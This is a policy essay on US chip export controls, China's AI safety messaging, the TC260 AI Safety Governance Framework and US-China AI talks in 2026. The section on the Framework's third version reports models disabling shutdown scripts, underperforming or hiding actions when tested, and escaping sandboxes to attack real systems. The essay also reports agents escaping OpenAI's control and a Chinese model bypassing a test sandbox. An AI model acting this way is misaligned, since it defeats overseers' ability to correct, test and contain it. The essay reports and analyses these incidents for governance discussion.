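A rule against dangerous models fails if a state that can build them stays outside it. Some American supporters of chip controls accept this. One is Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, a leading American AI developer. In a September 2026 essay, he called for continued restrictions on chip sales to China but also wrote that slowing AI worldwide "will require cooperation with China", according to ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026).

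But the controls partly determine which states can build the most dangerous models. In testimony to the US Senate, Chhabra (2025), speaking for Anthropic, called access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools the "most significant, controllable factor" that could let China close the gap. If the controls work, fewer states can build these models, and a safety agreement needs fewer members. If China gets the chips and tools anyway, it can still build them, and Washington needs it in the agreement.

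Chips have so far reached China despite the export controls. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) predicted that controls alone would largely fail to slow China down, partly because of smuggling, and ABC News noted that Chinese models are by some measures as capable as American ones. This strengthens China's claim to a seat in safety talks but weakens its complaint about being excluded. In November 2026, the state-run Global Times reported in *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China’s access to AI chips* that Chinese experts said the latest American rule would not curb China's steady development in AI. If they are right, the controls don't exclude China from much.

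### Does exclusion destroy trust?

The controls can easily breed suspicion. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute told the Associated Press that Beijing is asking what cooperation on the safety of the most advanced AI would look like if Washington restricts China's access to the computing power needed to build it. Xiao Qian, a scholar at Tsinghua University in Beijing, blames the wider attitude behind the controls, arguing in *AI Safety Is Where U.S.-China Cooperation Still Matters* that treating China exclusively as a strategic rival risks leaving less room for practical cooperation on shared risks.

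But the two governments have kept making agreements while Washington has restricted chip sales. In 2024, two years after the first chip rules, Xi and President Joe Biden agreed that humans must keep control of the decision to fire nuclear weapons. In May 2026, AFP recalled that agreement and reported that Xi and President Donald Trump had agreed to start a government dialogue on AI. Three days after Washington tightened the chip rules in November, Trump and Xi agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. In the same week, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the US would keep restricting chip sales, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

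American and Chinese researchers also kept cooperating on AI safety through a political freeze that climate and arms-control channels did not survive, according to *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation*, an essay from the University of California San Diego's China Focus. The essay attributes this to shared technical risks, close personal networks and the lack of any international body to assess AI risks the way the UN's climate panel assesses global warming. It also acknowledges that the research rarely reaches policymakers.

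These agreements required little of either government, since none of them, as reported, lets one inspect the other's AI developers. Exclusion probably limits how deep cooperation goes more than it prevents cooperation, and the chip controls are only one cause of that limit. Sun, in *How China and the U.S. Can Expand Artificial Intelligence Cooperation*, pointed to problems of verification and a persistent lack of strategic trust in arms control, both much older than the chip rules.

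Chinese officials who say that chip controls destroy trust and damage cooperation are predicting a natural reaction, but that reaction is also partly their government's choice. If dangerous AI threatens China as much as anyone, Beijing has its own reasons to reduce the danger, whatever Washington sells it. A columnist in the Jewish World Review made a related point, that governments should not barter chip access for promises on shared risks.

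The effect on competition is clearer, at least in chipmaking. According to The Cipher Brief, an American security publication, Chinese spending on semiconductor equipment rose more than 53 percent in early 2025, while overall chip investment dipped. But a country can race to build chip factories without skipping safety tests.

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, argued that countries that drop safeguards to outrun a rival endanger everyone and gain little, because leads in AI don't last. He noted that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from nine percent to two percent in thirteen months. But he was arguing against deregulation, not chip controls. A government could follow his advice and regulate its own developers strictly while still refusing to sell chips to China.

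### The safety case for chip controls

Beijing's argument leaves out the possible safety benefits of the controls. A shortage of chips slows a developer's progress towards dangerous capabilities as well as useful ones, whatever the developer intends.

Controls may also preserve a lead that gives a country time for safety testing. Two equally matched rivals can't easily stop for months of testing, because whichever stops will fall behind, but a country with a long lead can stop and still be ahead. Amodei told Jordan Schneider, in an interview for the newsletter ChinaTalk, that worrying about a race and supporting export controls "aren't really opposed", and he began his explanation with the case in which the United States and China are equally matched. After the Chinese company DeepSeek came close to American performance at lower cost, he made a stronger claim in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*,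 calling the controls "even more existentially important" than before.

This case holds only if the leader uses its lead to work on safety and the danger is fairly close, and neither is certain. The day after Amodei published his September essay, Trump played down calls to slow AI development and said that "whoever wins AI, wins". An article from Brookings, a think tank in Washington, argued that if superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right to loosen the controls, because they can damage other interests, such as American companies' dominance of the world market.

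The argument for equal access doesn't address what to do when a capability is too dangerous to spread. The Initiative's equal right has no exception for a model that could help an amateur make a virus. The US government has already faced a similar case. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny all foreign nationals access to its two most capable models, because of a possible way around their safeguards against cyberattacks. Anthropic couldn't tell its users' nationalities in real time, so it withdrew the models for everyone, according to Graylin and Rosenwasser. They doubt that export controls can stop such AI from spreading, but even if they are right, someone still has to decide who should have it.

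Fu's answer in Paris was open-source development, which she said carries risks but lets people find and fix faults sooner. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher on the same panel, replied that it also leaves the technology open to criminals, though he conceded that faults are easier to spot in an open model, according to the BBC's *China's ex-UK ambassador clashes with 'AI godfather' on panel*. Finding a fault in a model helps its developer repair the next version, but it doesn't remove the copies that people have already downloaded.

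### When restriction makes AI less safe

The best reply on Beijing's side is that restricting access without offering a supervised alternative moves risky activity out of sight, an argument that doesn't depend on equal rights. Gomes (2026), an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, made it in *The Open-Weight Paradox*. The paper is mainly about models that anyone can download, but it also cites a network that used false shipping papers to smuggle at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025. Nobody outside such a network knows where the chips are or what they are used to train.

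Rented computing power is easier to supervise, because the owner of the data centre knows the customer and can record how much it uses. Before the US rule of November 2026, the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, expected nearly a third of China's advanced computing power to come from overseas rentals by the end of 2027 and another 7 percent from smuggling, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs force Xi Jinping to weigh response before Trump summit* (2026). If Washington closes the rental market and some of that demand moves to smugglers, China will have less computing power, but outsiders will know less about how it uses the rest.

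Gomes's solution would not satisfy Beijing, however, because the Initiative asks for access without conditions, and he wants monitored cloud services and chips that can prove what they are running. Huang proposed something similar for poorer countries in 2023, urging Western governments to offer "equitable, safe, and structured access" to AI. The November rule still lets Chinese companies use data centres in the United States, which is a kind of supervised access, but it leaves them dependent on a rival government. Lee said that each country wants to prevent the other from establishing a technological chokepoint over it.

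Beijing's charge of overstretch also has some support. In *Rethinking the “Small Yard, High Fence” Framework*, Triolo argued that American controls had gradually widened from a few critical technologies to large parts of the chip and computing industries. As the controls widen, each one becomes harder to defend as a safety measure. This is a reason to limit them to the chips that matter for dangerous models, though Beijing asks for much more than that.

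### A pause between unequal states

An example with invented numbers shows where the two sides' arguments meet. Suppose that states A and B agree to stop training any model that could guide an amateur in making a dangerous virus. A controls the chips and sells few to B. A has 10 units of computing power a month, B has 2, and a model reaches the danger threshold after 60 units. State A gets there in 6 months, when B has used 12 units and needs another 24 months.

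If A stops, it has two years to detect cheating by B before B catches up. If B had as many chips as A, both would reach the threshold on the same day, and A would not have that time. The controls therefore make it easier for A to stop.

B's promise requires it to give up nothing for two years, but B has to believe that A has really stopped. If A secretly continues, B can't catch up or buy chips as insurance. B may therefore spend the pause building chip factories, which the agreement doesn't forbid. A may take the factories as a sign that B is preparing to break the agreement, and trust could collapse before either side has cheated.

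A state has reason to accept the pause if *p* × *L* is less than *D*, where *p* is the chance that the other state continues without being caught, *L* is the loss the first state would then suffer, and *D* is the harm it expects the pause to prevent. Chip controls lower *L* for A and raise it for B. Suppose *D* is 10 for both states, *L* is 30 for both when they have equal chips, and the controls change *L* to 10 for A and 60 for B.

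| Chance of undetected cheating | Equal chips | A controls the chips |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 4 | Both accept (7.5 each) | A accepts (2.5), B refuses (15) |
| 1 in 2 | Both refuse (15 each) | A accepts (5), B refuses (30) |

With a fair amount of trust, equal access produces a pause that both states accept, as Beijing's argument suggests. It produces no pause when there is little trust, while the controls at least let A stop alone, as Amodei's argument suggests. Verification matters more than chip access. If inspections cut the chance of undetected cheating below 1 in 6, B accepts a pause even with the controls in place. But B needs inspectors inside A's data centres, and A may be unwilling to admit them.

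No such pause was close in 2026. Trump played down calls for a slowdown, and Beijing dismissed them, as Rao reported.

### China's own restrictions

Beijing's complaint would be more persuasive if China did not use similar tools. In December 2024 it banned exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, which go into semiconductors, satellites and military equipment. According to The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026), the ban was retaliation for wider American chip controls, and China produces 99 percent of the world's primary low-purity gallium.

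In April 2025, after Trump announced new tariffs, China imposed export controls on seven rare earth elements, and broadened them that October. It suspended its ban on critical mineral exports in November 2025 after a trade truce and has since extended the suspension to 27 January 2027, according to VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026). Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund told VOA that general licensing requirements remained, along with a ban on exports to American military users.

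Beijing can defend its export controls on strategic metals as retaliation by saying that Washington started the dispute and that China eased off once there was a truce. But in Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026), Zhou Mi, a researcher at a Chinese trade institute, defended the controls partly as "safeguarding national security", a justification that Chinese officials call a pretext when Washington uses it.

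The sale of Manus is closer to AI. A company founded in China that later moved to Singapore launched Manus, an AI agent, in 2025. Meta announced in December 2025 that it was buying the company for about $2 billion. AP's *China blocks Meta from acquiring AI startup Manus* (2026) reports that China's National Development and Reform Commission prohibited the deal in April 2026 after a security review and gave no reasons. Beijing had earlier called the purchase a "conspiratorial" attempt to hollow out China's technology base and barred two of the founders from leaving the country, according to The Decoder's *China blocks Meta's $2 billion acquisition of AI startup Manus*. ChinaTechNews' *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (2026) reports that by August Meta was set to unwind the deal completely.

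A few weeks after the April decision, Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun called on Washington to join Beijing in developing and governing AI, AFP reported. In July the commission that had blocked the sale issued its plan for international AI cooperation. The decision also fit earlier policy, since China had extended its technology export controls to certain algorithms in 2020, two years before the American chip rules, according to Business Today's *China blocks Meta Manus deal amid rising scrutiny over AI tech transfers*.

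China is more open than the United States in one respect. Its companies mostly favour open-source models, which Americans can download, while Chhabra told the Senate that Anthropic had barred access from China and by Chinese-owned companies anywhere.

The inconsistency doesn't refute the argument about safety, because chip controls could make AI more dangerous even if Beijing restricts mineral exports. But Beijing's record does undermine its claim to equal access, since it also decides which technology is too sensitive to export. That record also gives Washington a reason not to depend on Beijing's goodwill. The two governments mainly disagree about who decides which technology is sensitive.

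### Two versions of hybrid framing

Americans also warn both that AI endangers everyone and that a rival is dangerous. According to The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, general worry about the misuse of advanced AI turned in 2021 and 2022 into worry about China, as an authoritarian state that might misuse AI or be the first to develop systems as capable as people. Companies have since made the point more fully than Trump, who talks mostly about winning. Anthropic wrote that democracies, "not authoritarian regimes", must lead in AI, and credited export controls with helping to defend their lead in computing power. Amodei warned that a Chinese lead "would pose grave danger for the United States and the world". Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and benefits from rules that hold them back.

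In this version the danger is China's possession of advanced AI, whereas in Beijing's it is an American policy, which Washington can reverse. Beijing can therefore condemn the controls and ask Washington to cooperate without contradicting itself, because lifting the controls would count as cooperation. On 17 November 2026 Guo called the new chip rule "economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction". Two days later Xi told Trump that the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control.

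American advocates of the controls have a harder time. China can't drop Communist Party rule to reassure them, so they have to ask for its cooperation while continuing to deny it chips. The Decoder noted that an essay Amodei published in June 2026 presented cooperation mainly as an alliance of democracies. By September he was saying China had to be involved in slowing AI down, but he still wanted the chip restrictions.

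The contrast is not absolute. China's 2023 report on American hegemony described a habit of domination going back decades, which comes close to treating the United States itself as the danger. On the American side, Bessent treated China as a partner in May 2026, when he said that the "two AI superpowers are going to start talking" and that they would work to keep the most powerful models away from non-state actors.

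The two versions are most alike in that each answers a danger to all humanity with a remedy that would help the speaker's own AI industry and put the rival at a disadvantage. Washington would keep its lead, while Beijing would get its chips. Scholars at Fudan University in Shanghai described the American debate as a "binary logic" of maintaining dominance and preventing China from catching up. Americans could just as bluntly describe Beijing's version as an attempt to catch up by calling the obstacles unsafe.

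## Does China act at home on the risks it warns about abroad?

China has had binding rules for generative AI since August 2023, two months before Xi announced the Initiative. Those rules mainly govern services that companies offer to the public. In Shanghai in July 2026, Xi stressed the danger that people might lose control of advanced systems, but Beijing has relied mostly on guidance to address it and has not told its developers to slow down.

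### What the law requires

The main binding rules are the Interim Measures for Generative AI Services, which apply to any company offering a service such as a chatbot to the public in mainland China. Poe Zhao, an analyst of Chinese technology, told The Indian Express that such a company may have to complete a security assessment and file with the regulator before launch. After launch, it must control content, protect users and label AI-generated material.

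The Measures also cover a model's training data and its annotation (the labels people attach to examples so that a model can learn from them), and officials may inspect both, along with the algorithms. Much of the Measures concerns content. A service's output must uphold "core socialist values", a requirement that reflects the worries about ideology that followed the release of ChatGPT. A chatbot could meet these content requirements and still be very good at breaking into computer networks.

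The Measures also cover only public services, so they don't apply to a company that trains a powerful model and uses it only in its own laboratory. According to Zhao, they may not apply to a company that publishes a model's weights, the trained numbers that let anyone run and modify it. This second gap matters a good deal in China, where developers favour open models.

Chinese regulators can inspect a developer's training data, but no Chinese rule gives an independent evaluator a continuing place inside a laboratory while it trains a model. No American law does either, though Amodei proposed such evaluators in his September essay. This gap matters because advanced models can do harm before anyone releases them. In July 2026, AI agents that had escaped from OpenAI's control broke into Hugging Face, a website where developers share models.

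Beijing has delayed AI products before. In 2023 Chinese companies held back their chatbots for months while the Cyberspace Administration finished the Measures, according to Outlook India's *AI ‘Breaking Loose’*, which draws on Reuters reporting. They released several major products once the rules took effect. This is good evidence that Beijing will accept a commercial cost for the sake of oversight, although companies could keep training models while they waited.

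### Three versions of the Framework

Officials have dealt with the more distant dangers in the AI Safety Governance Framework. TC260, the national standards committee for cybersecurity, has published a new version every September since 2024 under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration. *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (新华网, 2026), the notice of the third version on Xinhua's Chinese-language site, presented the series as a way of carrying out the Initiative. So the Framework has a diplomatic purpose as well as a domestic one, and TC260 published the third version in Chinese and English.

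Some of the companies that receive this guidance also helped write it. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American think tank, found that the contributors to version 2.0 included Alibaba and Huawei, as well as government-linked technical bodies, universities and research laboratories. It suggested the document might serve as a foundation for future policy.

Companies can ignore the Framework without breaking the law. But in a state television interview reprinted in 杭州网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), Wen Yuheng, who teaches AI law at the China University of Political Science and Law, said that following it may earn companies more trust from customers. He also called it a yardstick that regulators can use to judge companies. That gives Chinese companies a reason to take it seriously if they need a regulator's approval for their next product.

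The list of dangers has grown with each version:

| Version | Main additions | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2024 | Risks inside AI systems and risks from their use | Future AI might obtain resources, copy itself, become self-aware and seek power |
| 2.0, September 2025 | Wider effects on jobs and ethics; grading of risks | A sudden leap in intelligence might come first; preventing loss of control becomes a principle |
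| 3.0, September 2026 | Separate categories for AI agents and for robots | Some models have resisted shutdown, deceived evaluators and broken out of test environments |

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0* was cautious about the risk of AI escaping human control. It said only that this could not be ruled out, according to *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, a Reuters report published by Prothom Alo. Much of the framework dealt with ordinary engineering, recommending secure software development, evaluation and monitoring to make AI products safer and more reliable. The second version kept that structure and added detail, including principles for grading risks, according to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*.

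TC260 warned about loss of control in 2024, nearly two years before Xi's first known use of the phrase in connection with AI. It later followed Xi's lead. In the third version, TC260 called for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response to keep AI under human control, almost exactly as Xi had in Shanghai two months earlier.

### What the third version warns about

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) warns in its preface that AI already shows signs of recursive self-improvement, in which models help make better models and so speed up further progress. It says people should be alert to whether the technology will advance beyond their ability to foresee and control it.

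In its list of risks, TC260 warned that a model pursuing a goal might take system permissions and outside resources without authorization, get around safeguards, hide its real abilities or refuse a user's instructions. A separate box gives examples from industry reports. Some models altered or disabled the shutdown script to keep working after users told them to shut down. Others noticed they were being tested and deliberately performed worse or concealed what they had done. Some escaped from a test environment and broke into real systems to raise their scores.

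TC260 named no company, but the last example closely resembles the Hugging Face break-in. In 2024 the committee treated loss of control as a future possibility, and two years later it cited incidents. It concluded that such behaviour makes safety tests less reliable, because a model that recognizes a test may behave differently once it is in use.

Chinese models have had similar problems. In August 2026 researchers said that Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot, had bypassed a sandbox (a closed environment for testing software) run by Britain's AI Security Institute. Moonshot did not respond to Reuters' questions about it. On 1 September Wang Lihong, a senior official at the Cyberspace Administration, called for particular vigilance over advanced models that escape sandboxes and attack real systems.

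The committee also acknowledged that, although outsiders find it hard to audit a closed model's safeguards, users can remove or weaken those of an open model, and its developer cannot repair every copy. Bengio raised a similar objection against Fu in Paris. Beijing has nevertheless continued to promote open source. At a summit of the BRICS group of emerging economies in New Delhi on 12 and 13 September, Xi proposed an initiative on open-source AI, according to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun’s Regular Press Conference on September 14, 2026* (2026).

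### Chip controls on the list of AI risks

TC260 also included American chip policy in its list of risks. Under the risks of computing facilities, after faults in chips and backdoors in software components, it described a "supply chain security risk" (*gongyinglian anquan fengxian*, 供应链安全风险). It wrote that certain countries use technological monopoly and unilateral coercive measures such as export controls to create barriers to development and maliciously cut the global AI supply chain. It said this creates a serious risk that supplies of chips, software, tools and services will stop.

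Most of this wording, including the adverb *eyi* (maliciously), comes from the Initiative. But the Initiative did not name export controls, and it made the complaint in a proposal on equal rights. TC260 listed the complaint among AI's technical hazards, alongside poisoned training data and models that deceive evaluators. The pairing of AI safety with opposition to containment therefore appears in a safety manual for Chinese engineers as well as in speeches to foreign governments.

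This category makes some sense, because a hospital whose AI system depends on a foreign supplier could be left without repairs if the supplier had to withdraw. However, a shortage of chips for training new models slows Chinese developers down without making any existing model behave dangerously. The word *anquan* covers both cases, and TC260 did not separate them.

OhmyNews' *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고*, a South Korean analysis, called this clause the most noteworthy. It argued that Washington sees the risk as technology escaping human beings, while Beijing sees it as technology escaping the order of state and society, partly because of American controls. As support, it cited the third version's warnings about ideological security and "cognitive warfare". An appendix on trustworthy AI includes respect for national sovereignty and a right not to be forced to take sides. The contrast with Washington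 is too simple, since American officials also worry about hostile states, but the analysis is right that the Chinese list mixes dangers to humanity with dangers to the government.

### Who tests the models

Several Chinese bodies work on AI safety, but none clearly has the job of testing every advanced model. In February 2025, the month of Fu's speech in Paris, China launched the China AI Safety and Development Association as its counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety*, described it as a coalition of existing institutions whose main function was to represent China abroad. It also advised the government, but as of June 2025 it did not appear to be set up to test advanced models independently, unlike the British and American institutes.

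Fu Ying is a leading figure in the China AI Safety and Development Association, along with the computer scientist Andrew Yao and Xue Lan, an adviser to the State Council. Singer and colleagues found its leaders' claim of government support credible, but could not establish its exact relationship with the government. The association's Chinese name puts development before safety and calls it a research network, while its English name puts safety first, which makes it sound a little more like its foreign counterparts.

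More of the testing happens at the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry. The newsletter AI Safety in China reported that CAICT has a central role in safety evaluations and in Chinese companies' voluntary safety commitments. One CAICT report listed "alignment resistance" and AI self-awareness as frontier risks, meaning risks from the most capable models. It also contained CAICT's first full set of security results for models that write code.

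CAICT began another round of evaluations for 2026, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. ChinAI also mentioned a study that found random garbled characters could send a model into endless reasoning. That flaw is worth fixing, but it is a very different problem from a model deceiving its evaluators.

Officials admit that testing is incomplete. Wang Zhiwei, who works at a technical centre of the Cyberspace Administration, said that China urgently needs regular professional tests for poisoned training data, backdoors in open-source components and the strength of safeguards. 央广网, the website of China's national radio, reported his remarks in *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026). Another expert in the report described a system in which companies assess themselves, third parties check the results and regulators make spot checks. Under the Framework, developers may commission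 outside tests, but this is only guidance.

Standards may eventually fill some of the gaps. Zhou Bowen, director of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, chairs a standards group and told its first meeting that it should anticipate frontier risks. He also suggested that countries might recognize one another's evaluation results, which the Action Plan had raised for developing countries. But the TC260 priorities for 2026 listed by AI Safety in China mostly concern products already in use, such as AI agents and humanlike chatbots, and the protection of personal data.

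### Two readings of the record

On the more generous reading, Chinese officials are worried about AI and are turning that worry into rules in stages. Brian Tse, who runs Concordia AI, a safety research group based in Beijing and Singapore, said that Chinese and American experts largely agree on the risks and differ in "how risks are framed and prioritized". MIRI, an American research institute that has long warned of extinction from AI, is also hopeful in *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). It would have little reason to go easy on a government it considered careless.

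AI agents are the best example of guidance becoming law. In May 2026 the cyberspace regulator, the economic planning commission and the industry ministry issued joint guidelines that named "operational loss of control" as a risk. Developers were to improve their ability to detect, block and recover from improper behaviour by agents, and users were to keep the final say over decisions. TC260 published a practical guide to using agents securely in July, and on 18 September it opened a consultation on a second guide, for building them. China has also begun to draft a mandatory national standard for agent safety, which Tse said would be the first in the world.

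A more sceptical reader would point out that none of this would slow development. In the third version, TC260 called innovation and development the "first priority" (*diyi yaowu*, 第一要务) in the same sentence that made preventing risk its starting point and goal. Beijing wants AI in every industry. The third version also encourages regulatory sandboxes, trial schemes that let companies test new products under supervision with more tolerance for mistakes.

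China has been slower to make binding law on AI than to issue guidance. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* observed that the Cyberspace Administration had not rushed to issue new rules after those on generative AI, and that debates among Chinese academics seemed to have little influence on policy. China still has no comprehensive AI law, though in August 2026 Sun Xiaobo, a senior Foreign Ministry official, told a UN meeting that China was speeding up its research into one.

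The sceptics are right about the law, but that doesn't show that the concern is insincere. Governments often write guidance before law when a technology changes quickly, and a government that wanted only to impress foreigners could have stopped at diplomatic papers. It would hardly have needed an appendix on managing AI agents, which OhmyNews reports covers everything from giving an agent an identity to revoking its credentials. The evidence fits a government that takes the danger seriously but gives growth priority.

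The mandatory standard for agents will show more about Beijing's priorities than another version of the Framework would. If the standard requires developers to pass outside tests before release, some products will be delayed, as they were in 2023. A rule on models still in training would slow developers more, and Beijing has not proposed one.

### How China answered the calls to slow down

On 12 September 2026 Amodei published his essay calling for the industry to slow down, and over the same weekend the heads of OpenAI and xAI also called for slower development. Amodei also restated his case for chip controls and asked Washington to crack down on smuggling and on remote access to data centres abroad (Stan 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). Beijing could therefore attack the proposal without saying whether AI should develop more slowly.

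The next day, a Global Times editorial dismissed Amodei's essay as a "Cold War playbook", according to The Korea Times' *Beijing bristles at AI executive's 'fearmongering' about China* (2026). The editorial also turned his concern for safety against him. In the passage quoted in Mint's *AI development pace debate grows*, it claimed that removing China from global AI innovation would significantly raise the "risks of loss of control". None of the main official documents argues as directly that exclusion makes AI less safe. The editorial reasoned, at least as Mint reported it, that exclusion would make the world's development of AI costlier and more error-prone.

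The state security minister, Chen Yixin, published his essay on AI risks the same day. He named two American models, Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, as possible threats to China's critical infrastructure, and called for stronger AI security. His main concern was who holds the most capable models.

According to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance* (2026), Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun warned on 14 September that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would hamper global governance. Many reports took this as a rejection of the slowdown. Zhao read it more narrowly, as a reply to Amodei's claim that a Chinese lead would be dangerous, which took no position on any particular way of slowing down. Zhao's reading fits Guo's words better, although Guo also passed up a chance to support a slowdown.

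Guo gave a fuller answer the next day, after more questions about the warnings from American researchers. He said that because AI is developing at "an incredible speed", it was all the more important to strengthen safeguards promptly and keep it from getting out of control (ETV Bharat, *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings*, 2026). The English version of Xi's Shanghai speech had lost this connection between speed and safeguards. Guo cited the third version of the Framework, published the day before, as evidence of China's own efforts, and added that no country or company could find solutions alone.

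Trump also opposed slowing down, but on the grounds that the idea of an AI takeover was a "hoax". Guo accepted that AI could get out of control, and proposed safeguards and international rules while development continued. Senior executives at Chinese companies have generally not called for slower development as a safety measure either, Mint reported, citing Bloomberg.

Chinese experts discussed the question more openly at a forum in Hong Kong in December. Gao Wen, director of the Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen and a government adviser on AI, said "Development is paramount," according to The Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*. He would restrict only systems that could exceed their design limits or rewrite their own goals. Amodei's latest essay had proposed a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, so their positions were closer than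 the headline suggests, although Gao would leave most development alone.

Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI strategy, said that evidence and market forces should set the pace, not powerful people with vested interests. He compared AI with civil aviation, where strict safety rules coexist with constant innovation, and called for mandatory reporting of incidents. The comparison helps his case less than it seems to, because an airliner must pass regulators' tests before it carries passengers, and China has no equivalent requirement for an advanced model that a company uses only in-house.

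Xue, who moderated the session, raised a problem with Gao's narrower restriction. According to The Free Press Journal, he warned that even a model's developer may be unable to predict when it will exceed its limits. A regulator that waits for a system to exceed its design could therefore act too late, and would need tests during training to find out sooner.

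## What happens to the message when Washington tightens or loosens its chip controls?

The US government has tightened its chip controls several times since October 2023. Throughout, Chinese officials have mostly kept warning about AI, complaining about the controls, and taking part in talks on AI safety. The complaints vary in who makes them, how harsh they are, and whether Beijing follows them with trade measures of its own.

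| Episode | Who warned about AI | Who complained | Safety talks |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023: tighter chip rules | Xi, in the Initiative | The Initiative, in general terms; the Commerce Ministry, about the rules | China joined the British summit two weeks later |
| May 2024: Geneva talks on AI | The Chinese delegation | The same delegation, inside the meeting | Held |
| November and December 2024: nuclear statement, then wider chip rules | Xi, with Biden | Beijing banned mineral exports to the US | The leaders agreed on the statement before the rules |
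| May to July 2026: Beijing summit, then threats of sanctions | Xi, in Shanghai | Xi, in one sentence; the Commerce Ministry, harshly | Agreed in May, planned for September |
| September 2026: trade talks and state visit | The Foreign Ministry; TC260 | TC260; state media | First AI dialogue under the trade consultations |
| November 2026: rule on rented computing power | Xi, to Trump | The Foreign and Commerce ministries | Leaders discussed AI; no confirmation of the round set for 27 November |

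### Before the truce

China's messages on AI safety and US containment came out together in October 2023, when Xi announced the Initiative the day after Washington tightened its rules. The new rules evidently didn't deter Beijing from attending the Bletchley Park summit two weeks later, where it signed a declaration recognizing that the most advanced AI could cause serious harm. The rules did lead Beijing to split its complaint, with the Initiative objecting in general terms and the Commerce Ministry addressing the rules themselves.

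Chinese officials delivered both messages together in Geneva in May 2024, when they met American officials to discuss the risks of AI and used the meeting to protest against US "restrictions and suppression" in the field. This suggests that the delegation was not trying to keep the chip dispute out of the safety talks. But Beijing did not make an end to the restrictions a condition of attending, and six months later Xi and Biden reached their agreement on nuclear weapons.

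The Biden administration then widened its restrictions on chip technology and chipmaking equipment, and China retaliated in December 2024 by banning mineral exports. There is no sign that Beijing withdrew Xi's agreement on human control of nuclear weapons. This is the closest precedent for November 2026, when Washington again tightened the rules and Xi again discussed human control with an American president, but Beijing reacted quite differently in 2026.

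### A year of relative quiet

The trade truce that led China to suspend the mineral ban began in late October 2025, when Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea. The Business Times described a tacit bargain behind the truce, in which Washington would hold off on new technology restrictions as long as China kept supplying critical minerals. Neither side was entirely satisfied, and American officials repeatedly complained that Chinese rare earth magnets were arriving too slowly and in smaller amounts than they expected.

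The truce gave the AI talks a chance to start. Trump and Xi agreed on them at their Beijing summit in May 2026. In July, officials were still working out the attendees, venue and agenda, according to *英媒爆料：中美正计划9月举行AI会谈* (2026), a Reuters report relayed by the Chinese news site ifeng. ifeng also cited an American report that some members of the Trump administration wanted to ban Chinese models. Their enthusiasm for a ban had peaked after Moonshot released Kimi K3, a very large model that anyone could download.

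American officials then accused Chinese companies of "distillation", training a model on the answers of a stronger one, and threatened them with sanctions. On 27 July China's Commerce Ministry called the threats a typical form of "AI hegemony", according to Xinhua's *China urges U.S. to stop threatening sanctions against Chinese AI firms* (2026). The ministry argued that some Chinese models had come out too soon after their American rivals to be copies, that American companies distilled Chinese models too, and that nearly 200 American start-ups had asked their government not to cut off Chinese open-source models.

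In the same statement, the ministry said it hoped the two countries would strengthen their dialogue on AI and improve its governance. Ten days after Xi's mild complaint in Shanghai, a ministry that deals with trade had combined the harshest version of that complaint with a request for more talks. It did not threaten to cancel the talks planned for September or say that the American threats made AI less safe. Its arguments were about fairness and business, and it put the line about governance at the end, where Chinese statements about the United States often express hope for better relations.

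The US-China truce made major new chip rules less likely for a while, but the two governments still had many disputes, and Beijing objected each time. In October, ABC News' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026) reported that Beijing strongly opposed American sanctions on five companies linked to a former Google engineer accused of stealing intellectual property.

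### What happens when China can buy

Less is known about how Beijing behaves when Washington loosens its chip controls, because the US has done so less often. One case is Nvidia's H200, a chip one step below the company's best, which Chinese companies may buy under licence. In November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said there had been a "paucity of orders" for it because China was trying to build its own chips, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

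Bessent had a reason to say so, since weak demand makes the American controls look less painful. If he was right, permission to buy did little to satisfy Beijing. A licence can be refused next year, and a company that builds its business on the H200 stays dependent on the US government. Brian Wong, who teaches at the University of Hong Kong, told Bloomberg that China's main priority was to wean itself off the US within two to three years. A country with that plan may complain about every restriction and still be slow to use exemptions. It is therefore unclear how far Washington would have to loosen its controls before China stopped complaining.

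### AI moves into the trade talks

Beijing said very little before the first round of the AI dialogue. On 7 September 2026 a reporter asked China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs whether the talks would take place within weeks and what China expected from them. Mao Ning answered only that the two sides were in contact about AI.

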